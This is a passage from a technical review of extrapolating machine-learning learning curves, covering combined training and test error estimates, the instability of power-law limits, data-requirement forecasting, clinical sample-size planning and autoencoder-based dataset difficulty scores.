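The method also works if b and c differ. The difference between the errors is then (b + c)/n^α, so its line still gives the exponent and the total b + c. To divide that total between b and c, Cortes and colleagues used a weighted sum in which the two decaying terms cancel:

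c·(test error) + b·(training error) = a(b + c).

The right division is the one that makes this sum the same at every n. The exponents must be equal, because otherwise the difference is not a power law.

### Why the second curve helps

In the example, many curves would fit the two test errors alone. The limit would be 0.117 with an exponent of 1 and 0.065 with an exponent of 1/4. A third test error would determine the curve if it were exact. The true value at 6,400 examples is 0.1125. If the measurement is half a percentage point too high, the power law through the three points levels off at 0.114, and if it is half a point too low, at 0.067. The same mistake would change half the sum of the training and test errors, averaged over the three sizes, by less than 0.001.

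This sensitivity is a known weakness of fits to test error. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2012) reports an objection by Mukherjee and colleagues that error estimates from small training sets vary enough to distort the power-law fit. A fit to test error alone must infer the limit from the curve's bend. Training error approaches the same limit from the other side, so an estimate that uses both depends much less on the bend.

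This method assumes that the training and test error curves are symmetric. If c were 1.5 times b in the example, half the sum at 1,600 examples would be 0.094 instead of 0.100.

There are theoretical reasons to expect symmetry. Training finds the parameters that minimize the loss on the training set, which differ slightly from those that minimize the loss over the whole distribution. Compared with the latter, the trained parameters have a higher true loss and a lower training loss. The two losses have almost the same curvature near their minima, so these two differences are about equal in size. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari showed in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks* that for large n the expected training and test losses differ only in the sign of the 1/n term. For cross-entropy, Amari and Murata proved in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic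 Loss Criterion* that the training loss behaves as H0 − d/(2n), while the test loss behaves as H0 + d/(2n). Cortes and colleagues relied on statistical physics calculations for simple classifiers with many weights. These calculations give symmetric curves with an exponent between 1/2 and 1.

Linear regression shows how large n has to be. With more examples than features, the expected training error is σ²(1 − d/n), and the previous section gave the exact test error. For 50 features and a noise variance of 1, the true limit is 1:

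| Training examples | Training error | Test error | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.167 | 6.556 | 3.361 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 2.020 | 1.260 |
| 200 | 0.750 | 1.336 | 1.043 |
| 500 | 0.900 | 1.111 | 1.006 |

Half the sum of the training and test errors overestimates the limiting error by σ²d(d + 1)/(2n(n − d − 1)). This overestimate is always slightly smaller than the error from fitting a + b/n to the test errors at n and 2n examples. Measuring the training error therefore helps the estimate here at least as much as doubling the training set.

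These are averages over many training sets. Murata and colleagues point out that the training loss varies a lot from one training set to another. Its standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n gap the method relies on, so a single training set can give a poor estimate even when n is large.

Some learners also lack the symmetry altogether. The Gibbs learner draws its parameters at random, favouring those that are more probable given the data. Viering and Loog report that its test loss behaves as H0 + d/n while its training loss stays at H0. Averaging the two losses would therefore overestimate the limit, H0, which the training loss alone would give.

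### Forecasts for digit networks

Cortes and colleagues first trained a linear classifier with 256 inputs to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. It could not do this perfectly, so its limiting error was above zero. They fitted the two lines to errors from training sets of up to 2,560 examples and extrapolated to 15,360, six times as many. They called the prediction excellent and explained that the sum and difference quickly become straight lines for linear classifiers.

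They then checked a fully connected network with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs. The sum and difference, averaged over 20 training sets at each size, again followed straight lines. The result supported the model's shape for a nonlinear network, though it wasn't a forecast.

The practical test compared LeNet, a sparsely connected network for recognising digits, with a new version that had more feature maps, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. Training on 12,000 examples showed that the new network would beat the old one, but the researchers wanted to know by how much before spending three weeks on the full training. From measurements at three training-set sizes, they predicted that the new network's test error at 60,000 examples would be less than half that of the old one. They then ran the full training and reported that the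 predicted and measured errors agreed well.

Cortes and colleagues plotted these errors without printing the numbers, so it's hard to say how good the agreement was. They also tested only one forecast for one network. The method was originally developed to predict when one network would overtake another, but this test didn't show that it can, because the new network was already ahead at 12,000 examples. The test also checked only the error at 60,000 examples, not the limit a.

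A power law with offset has three constants, so test errors at three training-set sizes would have been barely enough to fit it. The training errors brought the total to six measurements for the same three constants.

The researchers also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents. They varied the difficulty by changing a penalty on the classifier's weights, and the exponent fell as the estimated limit rose. The error on a harder task therefore approaches a higher limit, and does so more slowly. Fitting error is unlikely to explain this, because fitting a power law to test errors alone usually gives too low a limit when the exponent is too small. No theory at the time explained the pattern, and the researchers suspected it came from the limited number of inputs.

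Fitting a curve to measurements from intermediate training-set sizes can also mislead. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues trained small networks on labels generated by another network of the same design, so they knew the lowest possible loss. For a network with 108 parameters, the 1/n law held only above about 3,000 examples. Between about 500 and 3,000, the loss fell faster because of an extra term in 1/n². A power law fitted in that range would have too large an exponent and level off too early, as happened with linear regression in the previous section. Müller and colleagues expected most practical problems to fall in this range.

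Plotting the sum of the training and test errors can help detect this. In the regression table, half the sum is still dropping between 100 and 200 examples, so the curves are not yet symmetric.

### When the training error is zero

The method works only when the training error is above zero and rising. In *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, Cortes, Jackel and Chiang describe a critical training-set size beyond which the learner can no longer fit every training example. Below that size the training error is zero, so half the sum of the two errors is half the test error. A network with a test error of 10% would have an estimated limit of 5%, regardless of its real limit.

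The nearest-neighbour rule never reaches a critical size, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour and the training error stays at zero. In the first section's example, the rule's test error approaches 1/3, so half the sum of the training and test errors would approach 1/6. No classifier could achieve that, because the Bayes error is 1/4.

The average of the training and test errors can still be a poor estimate of the limit just past the critical size. In the regression example, the critical size is 50, the number of features. At 60 examples, the training error is already above zero and rising, but the average is more than three times the true limit.

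If a network has enough parameters to memorise all its available training data, as many modern image classifiers do, the training set is below the network's critical size. The training error is then zero and can't help estimate the limit, so only the test error can be extrapolated. A stronger penalty on the weights could raise the training error above zero, but the estimated limit would then apply to the penalised network.

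Smith and colleagues split the error without using training error. They trained each learner repeatedly on different subsets of the data and recorded its predictions for held-out examples. The variance is the part of the error caused by predictions changing with the training set. It usually shrinks as n grows, while the rest, which they call bias, stays more stable and can serve as an estimate of the limit.

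This wouldn't work for the nearest-neighbour rule, though, because the rule copies a single noisy label, so its variance never disappears. In the example above, the variance approaches 1/6, and the remaining error is again 1/6 instead of the true limit of 1/3.

### Estimating the noise in a dataset

Cortes, Jackel and Chiang later used the mean of the training and test errors to estimate a dataset's Bayes error, which wrong labels, inaccurate measurements and missing information can all raise. They used this mean to estimate the limiting error of a small network, then of larger and larger ones. A small network may be unable to represent the true pattern, which makes its limiting error too high. Once the networks are flexible enough, the estimate should stop falling, and the remaining error is due to noise in the data.

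Mohr and van Rijn call the resulting plot a capacity curve. It can guide data collection. If a classifier's error is already close to the noise level, collecting new features is more worthwhile than collecting new examples.

The test case was predicting whether a long-distance connection in AT&T's telephone network would have serious trouble in the following week, based on 21 days of its error counts. There were 14,512 training examples and 1,813 test examples. Always predicting "no trouble" would be wrong about 33% of the time.

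Cortes, Jackel and Chiang trained networks with 3 to 40 hidden units. The lowest test error was 29%, with five hidden units. The mean of the training and test errors fell as the networks grew, then flattened at about 24% with around 30 hidden units. A second method, which assigns each case to the nearest of a set of learned reference points, gave 25%. They conjectured that no learner could get below about 25% on these data. The error counts may not contain enough information to predict trouble, so this limit doesn't imply that a quarter of the labels were wrong.

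The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both used the same data and assumed the same symmetry. No classifier's test error came within four percentage points of the supposed floor, so the experiment can't distinguish a floor of 25% from one of 28%.

The procedure needs large networks to represent the true pattern, but larger networks come closer to memorising a training set of fixed size. At 30 hidden units, the mean of the training and test errors is 24% and the test error is at least 29%, so the training error is at most 19%. With enough additional units, the training error would reach zero and the mean, which serves as the estimate, would fall to half the test error.

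Cortes and Jackel's patent on the procedure, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, requires a training set above the critical size. They suggest doubling the network's capacity until successive estimates differ by no more than 5–10%. They acknowledge that the estimates could level off more than once, which might make this rule stop too early, but they consider this rare.

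## Deep image classifiers: good forecasts near the data, uncertain limits

When an image classifier memorises its training data, only its test error is left to extrapolate. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted the power law with offset to the test errors of such networks. The fitted curves predicted the error well near the training-set sizes they measured, but small changes in the data greatly changed the asymptote.

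### Testing the power law on image classifiers

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Hoiem and colleagues trained each network design on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class. They divided the training images into non-overlapping parts, which allowed 16 training runs at the smallest size but only one at the largest.

To check the formula, they left out one size at a time, fitted the curve to the other four and predicted the error at the size left out. Across 16 classifiers, the predictions were off by 1.04 percentage points on average. The prediction for 400 images per class, twice the largest size in the fit, was off by 0.85 points. The prediction for 25 images per class was the least accurate, off by 2.40 points. Below 25 images per class, the errors no longer followed a power law, because a classifier that has learned almost nothing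 can't do much worse than chance.

Hoiem and colleagues gave noisier measurements less weight in these fits. One or two runs are too few to estimate a variance, so they assumed that the variance is a constant plus a term proportional to 1/n, and estimated only the second term from each curve. Without weights, the average prediction error rose from 1.04 to 1.21 points.

Hoiem and colleagues then tested the stability of their fits on Places365, a set of scene photographs. For one network, they measured the average error and its spread at 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class. They then drew a random error at each size from those distributions and fitted a curve to the four values, repeating this 100 times. The fitted error and slope at 400 images hardly changed across fits, and the power law predicted the error at 1,600 images better than three alternative formulas. The asymptote, however,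 varied widely. They took 1,600 images per class, four times the largest size used in the fits, as the limit of accurate extrapolation.

### Why noise moves the limit so far

Three anchors are enough to show the cause. Take training-set sizes in a constant ratio r, such as 100, 200 and 400, with errors y1, y2 and y3. Under the power law y = a + b·n^(−c), each step multiplies the distance to the asymptote by the same factor, q = r^(−c). Therefore

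(y2 − a) / (y1 − a) = (y3 − a) / (y2 − a),

and solving for a gives

a = (y1·y3 − y2²) / (y1 + y3 − 2·y2).

The denominator is the first drop in error, y1 − y2, minus the second, y2 − y3. It measures how much the curve flattens and is small over a short range. If the true curve is 0.10 + n^(−0.5), the errors at 100, 200 and 400 examples are 0.2000, 0.1707 and 0.1500. The drops, 0.0293 and 0.0207, differ by only 0.0086. If the middle measurement is 0.002 too high, the first drop shrinks and the second grows by that amount, which removes almost half of the difference.

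| Training-set sizes | Limit if the middle error is 0.002 too high | Limit from exact errors | Limit if the middle error is 0.002 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 400 | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| 100, 400, 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.107 |

A mistake of a fifth of a percentage point thus moves the limit by up to six points when the sizes double, but by no more than one when they quadruple. The same mistake changes forecasts close to the data much less. At 800 examples, the three curves in the first row give errors of 0.131, 0.135 and 0.139.

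Noise also makes the fitted limit and exponent rise or fall together. In the first row, the fit with a limit of 0.037 has an exponent of 0.26, and the fit with a limit of 0.122 has an exponent of 0.74, although the true exponent for both fits is 0.5. Hoiem and colleagues noticed that their curves with large exponents tended to have high limits, and suggested that such networks learn quickly but settle too early near their starting point. Noise could produce at least part of that pattern.

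### What range and how many repeats a limit needs

Suppose all three measurements have independent noise with standard deviation s. If the noise is small, the estimated limit has a standard deviation of about

s·√(1 + 4q² + q⁴) / (1 − q)².

With an exponent of 0.5, the multiplier of s is 21 when the sizes double at each step and 5.7 when they quadruple. With an exponent of 0.25, the curve approaches its limit more slowly, and the multiplier rises to 82 for doubling and 21 for quadrupling. Reducing it to 5.7 would require sizes that grow 16-fold at each step, so the largest training set would have to be 256 times the smallest.

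Hoiem and colleagues set the variance due to random initialisation and optimisation at 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. With one run at each of three training-set sizes, each double the last, and an exponent of 0.5, the estimated limit would have a standard deviation of three percentage points from this noise alone, and the choice of training images adds more.

Averaging m independent runs at each size divides s by √m. If single runs have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, estimating the limit to within one point takes about 110 runs per size at 100, 200 and 400 examples, but only about 8 at 100, 400 and 1,600. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, one run at each of the three sizes takes three times as long in the wider design, but that design still needs less than a quarter of the total computation because it needs far fewer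 runs.

It also needs 1,600 labelled examples instead of 400, and people usually extrapolate because they don't have those labels. Adding smaller training sets would widen the range without more labelling, but very small sets tend not to follow the power law. More repeats can't fully replace more data, because they all draw on the same 400 examples.

### Fixing the exponent

Fixing the exponent in advance makes the estimated limit much more stable. Hoiem and colleagues used −0.5, because many theoretical bounds on a learner's error shrink as 1/√n. The curve is then a straight line when plotted against 1/√n, and linear regression gives the limit as its intercept. In the worked example at 100, 200 and 400 examples, a mistake of 0.002 in the error measured at 200 moves the intercept by only 0.001.

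Fixing the exponent made the predictions for left-out sizes somewhat worse, raising the average error from 1.04 to 1.42 points. It can distort the estimated limit far more. If the true curve is 0.10 + n^(−0.3), a fit with the exponent fixed at −0.5 to noise-free errors at 100, 200 and 400 examples gives a limit of 0.182, which is eight points too high. The fitted curve still passes within 0.002 of every measurement, so ordinary noise would hide the misfit.

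Hoiem and colleagues list fits of both kinds for each of their networks. The fixed-exponent fits use only the three largest sizes:

| Network | Fitted error at 400 images per class, free / fixed exponent | Estimated limit, free / fixed exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch, Places365 | 57.9% / 57.6% | 33.2% / 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 | 27.7% / 27.8% | −2.2% / 9.2% |
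| Pretrained ResNet-50, only last layer retrained, CIFAR-100 | 28.6% / 28.7% | 13.5% / 23.1% |
| The same with a network twice as wide | 28.8% / 28.8% | 21.8% / 24.5% |

ResNets are a standard family of image networks, and the number in each name is the number of layers. For the network in the first row, the two curves nearly agree at 1,600 images per class, predicting errors of 50.4% and 51.0%, but their limits differ by 11 points. In the last two rows, the free fits suggest that the wider network would be eight points worse with unlimited data, while the fixed fits give a difference of about one point. Even the free exponents were partly constrained, because the fitting procedure penalised values far from −0.5.

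No experiment can check these limits directly. Fixing the exponent makes different curves easier to compare and avoids most of the negative limits, but the estimates are stable only because the curve's tail is assumed to have a particular shape. The theory of linear and kernel regression shows that exponents can differ a lot between problems.

Hoiem and colleagues recommended comparing classifiers by two numbers that describe the curve near the data, where the fit is reliable. The first is the error at a chosen size N. The second, β, which they call data-reliance, is the slope of the curve at N when plotted against 1/√n, divided by √N. Quadrupling the data should lower the error by about β/2, and using a quarter of it should raise the error by about β. For the ResNet-18 in the table, β is 12.9, so quadrupling the data to 1,600 images per class should lower the error from 57.9% to about 51.5%.

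### From a target to a number of examples

Many users of learning curves want to know how much data will reach a given error. Turning the power law around gives

n = (b / (target − a))^(1/c).

The estimated limit a appears in the denominator, so the answer is extremely sensitive to errors in a when the target is close to the limit. On the curve 0.10 + n^(−0.5), reaching an error of 0.12 takes 2,500 examples. If the middle measurement, at 200 examples, is 0.002 too high, the three-point fit gives about 1,290. If it is 0.002 too low, the fitted limit is 0.122, which implies that no amount of data will reach the target. With a wider range of 100, 400 and 1,600 examples, the same shifts of 0.002 in the middle measurement give about 2,330 and 2,760.

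Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, using networks that classify images, detect objects and label regions of a scene. In one example, a network needed roughly 900,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to measurements on up to 600,000 images. The predicted accuracies at 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, and the resulting estimates of how much data was needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images.

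The formula that forecast accuracy best could also give the worst estimates of how much data was needed. With only 10% of ImageNet, a curve based on the arctangent had a typical forecast error of 3.2 points, compared with 23.9 for the power law. But it estimated that reaching the 67% target would take about 4.5 million images, five times the number needed. The power law usually underestimated the number.

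Mahmood and colleagues proposed collecting data in up to five rounds, retraining and refitting after each one. They also raised the target by a fixed margin, which they chose by simulating data collection on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. On ImageNet, in the worst case across targets, using the power law yielded 43% of the necessary data in one round and 85% over five. Adding the margin raised the five-round figure to 107%. The margin was risky with only one round. In a task that maps the surroundings of a car, it changed the power law's result from 58% of the necessary data to nearly 25 times too much.

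These were simulations on existing datasets, and every target score was below the score reached with the full dataset. They are good evidence that refitting the curve as data arrives helps, but they don't test the estimated limits.

### Forecasting from a few images per class

A network pretrained on a large image collection can be useful after seeing only a few examples of each new class. In this small-sample range, its error on logarithmic axes often falls slowly at first and then faster. A power law fitted to the slow part can greatly overestimate the data needed to reach a target error.

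In 2023, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, proposed a piecewise power law to handle this. The Amazon researchers modelled the logarithm of the error in two parts:

log(error) = θ1 + θ2·log n + θ3·(log n)², for n up to N

log(error) = θ4 + θ5·log n, for n above N.

On logarithmic axes, the function is curved before the change point N and straight after it. The two parts must have the same value and slope at N, which determines θ4 and θ5 and leaves four unknowns: θ1, θ2, θ3 and N.

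For most classification datasets, the fit used training sets with one to five images per class. If the change point N lies beyond that range, these measurements don't directly show it, yet it determines how long the curve keeps bending. Jain and colleagues therefore predicted N with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on complete learning curves from other datasets. Its inputs were the number of classes and the few measured training-set sizes and accuracies. They then fitted the other three constants by least squares.

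Over 16 classification datasets, the method reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 9.2 percentage points with the ordinary power law to 5.8. Choosing the best N with hindsight would have given 3.8. Even with N three times too large or too small, the method still beat the power law on average. It did less well on datasets that require fine distinctions, with errors of 17 points for car models and 19 for aircraft types.

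Jain and colleagues use a confidence bound to limit how much data to collect based on one fit. They calculate a standard deviation for the predicted accuracy at each n from the uncertainty in the fitted constants. They stop collecting at the size where three standard deviations reach a chosen threshold, usually 5 percentage points. They then train at that size, add the result to the fit and predict again.

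In the leading example, the power law's estimate was 12 times the data needed, and the piecewise version's was 1.9 times. With the bound, the piecewise version reached the target in two steps and used 1.2 times the data needed.

Results on the other datasets suggest that the bound often matters more than the better curve. For one collection of aircraft photographs, the power law gave an estimate of about 40 times the necessary data, and the piecewise version about 70 times. Adding the bound reduced this to twice the necessary amount. For a set of cassava leaf images, the power law's estimate was less than three times the necessary amount. The piecewise version's was about 90 times, which the bound reduced to 1.5 times. The bound can be too optimistic because it is calculated as if the formula and the predicted change point were correct, but stopping early to take another measurement corrects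 many of the mistakes.

The piecewise power law predicts that error goes to zero as n grows, because its straight part has no offset, so it doesn't estimate a limit. Jain and colleagues found that leaving the offset out of an ordinary power law made little difference to forecasts from a few images per class, and improved forecasts somewhat when the fit used 30% of the data. They saw no levelling-off within their datasets. Including an offset can therefore make forecasts worse even if the offset is real, when the measurements are too far from the limit to estimate it.

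### Planning data collection in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use the power law with offset for planning. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) fitted it to the performance of classifiers for 21 findings on chest X-rays. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The training sets had 5 to 50 positive cases, with ten runs at each size. They used the fits to estimate how many cases would give an AUC of 0.90.

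The estimates ranged from 8 cases to more than a million. Much of this range reflects real differences between networks. Pulmonary fibrosis took an estimated 8 cases with a network pretrained on X-rays and 2,545 with one pretrained on everyday photographs. But the fit also restricted the limit to between 0.8 and 1.0, even for a network whose AUC with all the available data was 0.45. The fitted limit of such a curve depends more on the bound than on the data. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the forecast for the network pretrained on X-rays was 67 cases, but it scored only 0.81 when trained on all the available data, which suggests that the forecast was much too low.

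Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students run the same protocol on tabular datasets, such as bank and customer records. The students used the same random seed but handled details such as missing values differently. These choices alone made the fitted exponent vary by about 14% on average. If the limit stays the same, lowering the exponent by 14% raises an estimated requirement of 10 times the current data to 14.5 times.

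Ding also published a table of the data needed for an AUC of 0.85, with warnings that other planners could copy. The table marks estimates more than ten times the largest measured size as unreliable, and labels the target unreachable for a model whose fitted limit is worse than the target. One marked estimate, for a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, is 2.8 billion rows. Some unmarked estimates are also fragile. Predicting which telephone customers will leave takes an estimated 16,500 rows, about three times the largest training set. The fitted limit is an error (1 minus the AUC) of 0.137, very close to the target of 0.15. With the other constants unchanged, lowering or raising the limit by 0.005 would change the estimate to roughly 7,000 or 51,000 rows, respectively.

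Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, found that a logarithm described the accuracy of networks that recognise human activities from motion sensors. They recommend collecting data until the curve comes within a set distance of its "asymptotic maximum", but a logarithm has no maximum because it keeps rising as data are added.

Some decisions need only a ranking of methods. *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification* (Didyk, Yarish and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 networks on photographs of plants, and the network that performed best with 1,800 images ranked fifth with 90,000. Fitted curves can help rank methods even when their estimated limits are inaccurate. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) fits curves to the first 10–30% of the labels to choose between methods for selecting medical images to label. On two datasets, the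 choice matched the best method from 20% of the labels onward, and on two others it settled by 25–30%.

Researchers are also choosing training runs more systematically. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) select each new run by how much it should improve the forecast for the expensive runs of interest. Their forecasts often came close to those fitted to the full set of runs, for about 10% of the training cost.

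In medicine, researchers often have to justify a sample size before they have much data. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) describe the accuracy of extrapolating learning curves from pilot data as variable. Their software, pmsims, simulates patients instead. The user enters the performance expected from a very large sample and how far below it the model may fall. The software then searches for the smallest sample at which 80% of the simulated models stay within that margin. This is stricter than requiring adequate average performance, because the average can be adequate even when many models are poor.

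This approach takes the limit as an input, so a wrong guess makes the calculated sample size wrong. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that overstating the achievable performance leads to too small a sample, and advises researchers to be conservative. It also notes that formulas derived for regression don't apply to machine-learning models such as random forests, which may need substantially more data.

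The methods still give widely different sample sizes. For a logistic regression with ten predictors and an outcome that affects 6.3% of patients, Shamsutdinova and colleagues obtained recommendations ranging from 200 to 6,000 patients. Part of the spread comes from different performance targets, but two simulation tools with the same target gave 940 and 3,510. Machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many patients on average. *A Statistical Approach to Estimating Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that rigorous, practical guidance for such models in clinical studies is still limited.

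## Measuring how hard a dataset is: extrapolating reconstruction error ratios

Planning data collection from a learning curve requires training the same classifier many times, and the result applies only to that classifier. In *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (December 2024), Jacob Marks, Brent Griffin and Jason Corso of the image-data company Voxel51 measure how hard a labelled image dataset is without training a classifier on it. They compute a difficulty score in minutes, track how it changes with the number of images per class, and fit a saturating rational function to estimate the score at unlimited data.

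The fitted curves follow the measurements closely on six of the eight reported datasets. On the other two, the score stays so close to 1 that there is almost no variation to fit. The extrapolated limits are untested on all eight.

### From images to a ratio

The method starts with a pretrained network, usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. For each class in the dataset, Marks and colleagues train a small autoencoder on the features of that class's images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. Each one here compresses the features to ten numbers, with one hidden layer of 256 units before the compressed numbers and another after. The training objective also includes a term from UMAP, a method for drawing maps of high-dimensional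 data. This term helps the autoencoders learn which images of the class lie close together.

An autoencoder trained only on cats should rebuild the features of a new cat better than those of a truck. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original features and the rebuilt ones. Its size depends on the features and on the autoencoder, so it means little by itself. Marks and colleagues therefore divide one error by another:

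χ(x) = (error of the autoencoder for x's own class) / (smallest error among the autoencoders for all other classes)

They call this a reconstruction error ratio. If the cat autoencoder rebuilds a cat picture with an error of 0.40, and the best of the others, the dog autoencoder, has an error of 0.50, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the image fits its labelled class best, while a ratio above 1 means another class fits it better, because the image is ambiguous, the label is wrong or the autoencoders are poor. When the ratio is near 1, the method can hardly tell the two classes apart.

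The dataset's difficulty score is χ̄, the average of χ over all images. This average can be above 1 even when most images fit their own class better than another. For example, if 80% of the images have a ratio of 0.95 and the rest have 1.25, the average is 1.01.

A catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a 2021 measure by Van Looveren and Klaise that compares the reconstruction errors of two autoencoders, each trained on a different class. Van Looveren and Klaise used it to judge whether an image altered to change a classifier's answer looks like the new class. Marks and colleagues later applied the comparison to every image in a dataset and used the average as a measure of difficulty.

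### How well the score tracks error rates

To check that the score measures difficulty, Marks and colleagues computed it for 19 image datasets and compared it with the lowest published error rate for each. They took most of these rates from the website Papers with Code in September 2024. The rates ranged from 0.13% on MNIST (handwritten digits) to 28.3% on Places205 (scene photographs).

The correlation between the score and the logarithm of the error rate was 0.639, or 0.780 without one outlier, a collection of flower photographs. Marks and colleagues suspect that their data split caused the outlier. They pooled the images and drew a random 90% for the analysis, whereas the published record uses the original split, which may be harder or easier.

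A correlation of 0.639 means the score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the logarithm of the error rate, and 0.780 means about 61%. With 19 datasets, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.639 correlation runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.85. The score clearly carries some information about difficulty, but it can't replace a measured error rate. The 0.780 correlation depends on removing a point after seeing that it didn't fit.

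The score also depends on which network supplies the features. Scores based on CLIP and on DINOv2, another large pretrained network, agreed fairly well with each other and with the error rates. Scores based on an older pretrained ResNet were only weakly related to the CLIP and DINOv2 scores or to the error rates. Even among the good networks, a dataset's score changes with the features, so adding data would not lead to a single correct value.

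### Eight fitted curves

To see how the score depends on the amount of data, Marks and colleagues trained the autoencoders on n images per class and averaged the ratio over the whole dataset. They repeated this for several values of n and fitted

χ̄_n = (χ̄∞·n^1.808 + γ1) / (n^1.808 + γ2).

This is the saturating rational function from the first section, with c = 1.808, k = γ2 and a starting value y0 of γ1/γ2. Here n is the number of images per class. The exponent is the same for every dataset, so each dataset has three constants to fit. The table lists the published constants and R², along with the starting value and half-saturation size that the constants imply.

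| Dataset | γ1 | γ2 | Start, γ1/γ2 | Limit, χ̄∞ | Half-saturation size, images per class | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19,755.34 | 19,875.82 | 0.9939 | 0.8411 | 238 | 0.9986 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 29,558.87 | 29,738.47 | 0.9940 | 0.8471 | 298 | 0.9983 |
| EuroSAT | 41,763.83 | 41,981.35 | 0.9948 | 0.8513 | 361 | 0.9984 |
| MNIST | 25,904.07 | 26,032.33 | 0.9951 | 0.8566 | 277 | 0.9986 |
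| CIFAR-100 | 23,629.23 | 23,660.84 | 0.9987 | 0.9478 | 263 | 0.9993 |
| Stanford Dogs | 10,564.68 | 10,565.00 | 1.0000 | 0.9801 | 168 | 0.9986 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 290.81 | 291.17 | 0.9988 | 1.0027 | 23 | 0.9429 |
| DeepWeeds | 3,580.11 | 3,578.83 | 1.0004 | 1.0071 | 92 | 0.9562 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, EuroSAT contains satellite images, and the last three datasets cover dog breeds, aircraft models and weed species.

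All eight curves start within 0.007 of 1, although the formula doesn't require it. This is probably because autoencoders that have seen almost no images have learned nothing specific to their classes, so they all rebuild a given image about equally badly and the ratio of their errors is close to 1. As the number of images grows, each autoencoder specialises and the ratio moves away from 1. In practice, fitting a curve therefore means estimating only how far it moves from 1 and how quickly.

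The curves are S-shaped because the exponent is above 1. They are steepest at about half the half-saturation size, and they cover 90% of the distance to the limit at 3.4 times the half-saturation size. For CIFAR-10, these points are at around 120 and about 800 images per class, respectively.

CIFAR-10 has far more than that. *SubZeroCore* (2025), a study of how to choose small training subsets, reports 50,000 training images in ten classes, or 5,000 per class. If the measurements went up to that size, the fitted curve had already covered over 99% of the distance to its limit, so estimating the limit required almost no extrapolation. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, enough to cover 76% of the distance.

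Stanford Dogs has about 154 images per class after the 90/10 split, fewer than its half-saturation size of 168, so the measurements cover at most 46% of the fitted change. The fitted curve is at 0.991 with 154 images per class, and the rest of the drop to its limit of 0.980 is extrapolated. Covering 90% of the change would take about 570 images per class. The fit's R² of 0.9986 is the same as CIFAR-10's, so R² alone doesn't distinguish a limit that the data nearly reached from one that is mostly extrapolated.

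### What the shared exponent assumes

For Stanford Dogs, the limit depends heavily on the exponent of 1.808. Take the published curve's values at 100 and 150 images per class and keep its starting value. Curves with other exponents can pass through the same two points:

| Exponent | Difference from the published curve at 50 images | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0002 lower | 0.969 |
| 1.808 | none | 0.980 |
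| 2 | 0.0001 higher | 0.983 |

Telling these curves apart would require measurements accurate to about one part in ten thousand. Changing the exponent from 1.808 to 1.5 lowers the estimated limit by 0.011, which is more than the total fitted drop between no data and 154 images. As in the earlier section on image classifiers, fixing the exponent stabilizes the estimated limit but doesn't make it correct.

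Marks and colleagues found their exponent empirically, so sharing it across datasets is less safe than if it were derived from theory. They also report that two related ratios follow the same form with the same exponent. This is some support for a common shape, though all three ratios come from the same autoencoders and images.

An exponent of 1.808 is high compared with those in the theory covered earlier. Far beyond the half-saturation size, each doubling of the data removes about 71% of the remaining distance to the limit, compared with half under the 1/n decay typical of models with a fixed number of parameters. In the linear regression example, a power law fitted to fairly small samples had almost the same exponent, 1.79, and put the limit too high. If the autoencoders behave similarly, the true limits for the falling curves are somewhat lower than the published ones, with the largest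 difference for Stanford Dogs. However, an average of ratios needn't decay at the same rate as a squared error, so the high exponent is a reason to test the tail but not evidence that it's wrong.

### Does the score depend on sample size?

In *How difficult is your dataset REALLY?*, an online announcement of the paper, Corso writes that the method needs only 100 labels per class and that the difficulty estimate is "surprisingly independent of the dataset size". The fitted curves support the claim of independence for the ranking of the datasets but not for the score.

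At 100 images per class, the CIFAR-10 curve has covered only 17% of the distance to its limit, and its score is 0.968, compared with 0.841 at the limit. For EuroSAT, the scores are 0.982 and 0.851. Ranking the eight datasets by their fitted scores at 100 images per class still gives the same order as at the limit, except that MNIST and EuroSAT change places.

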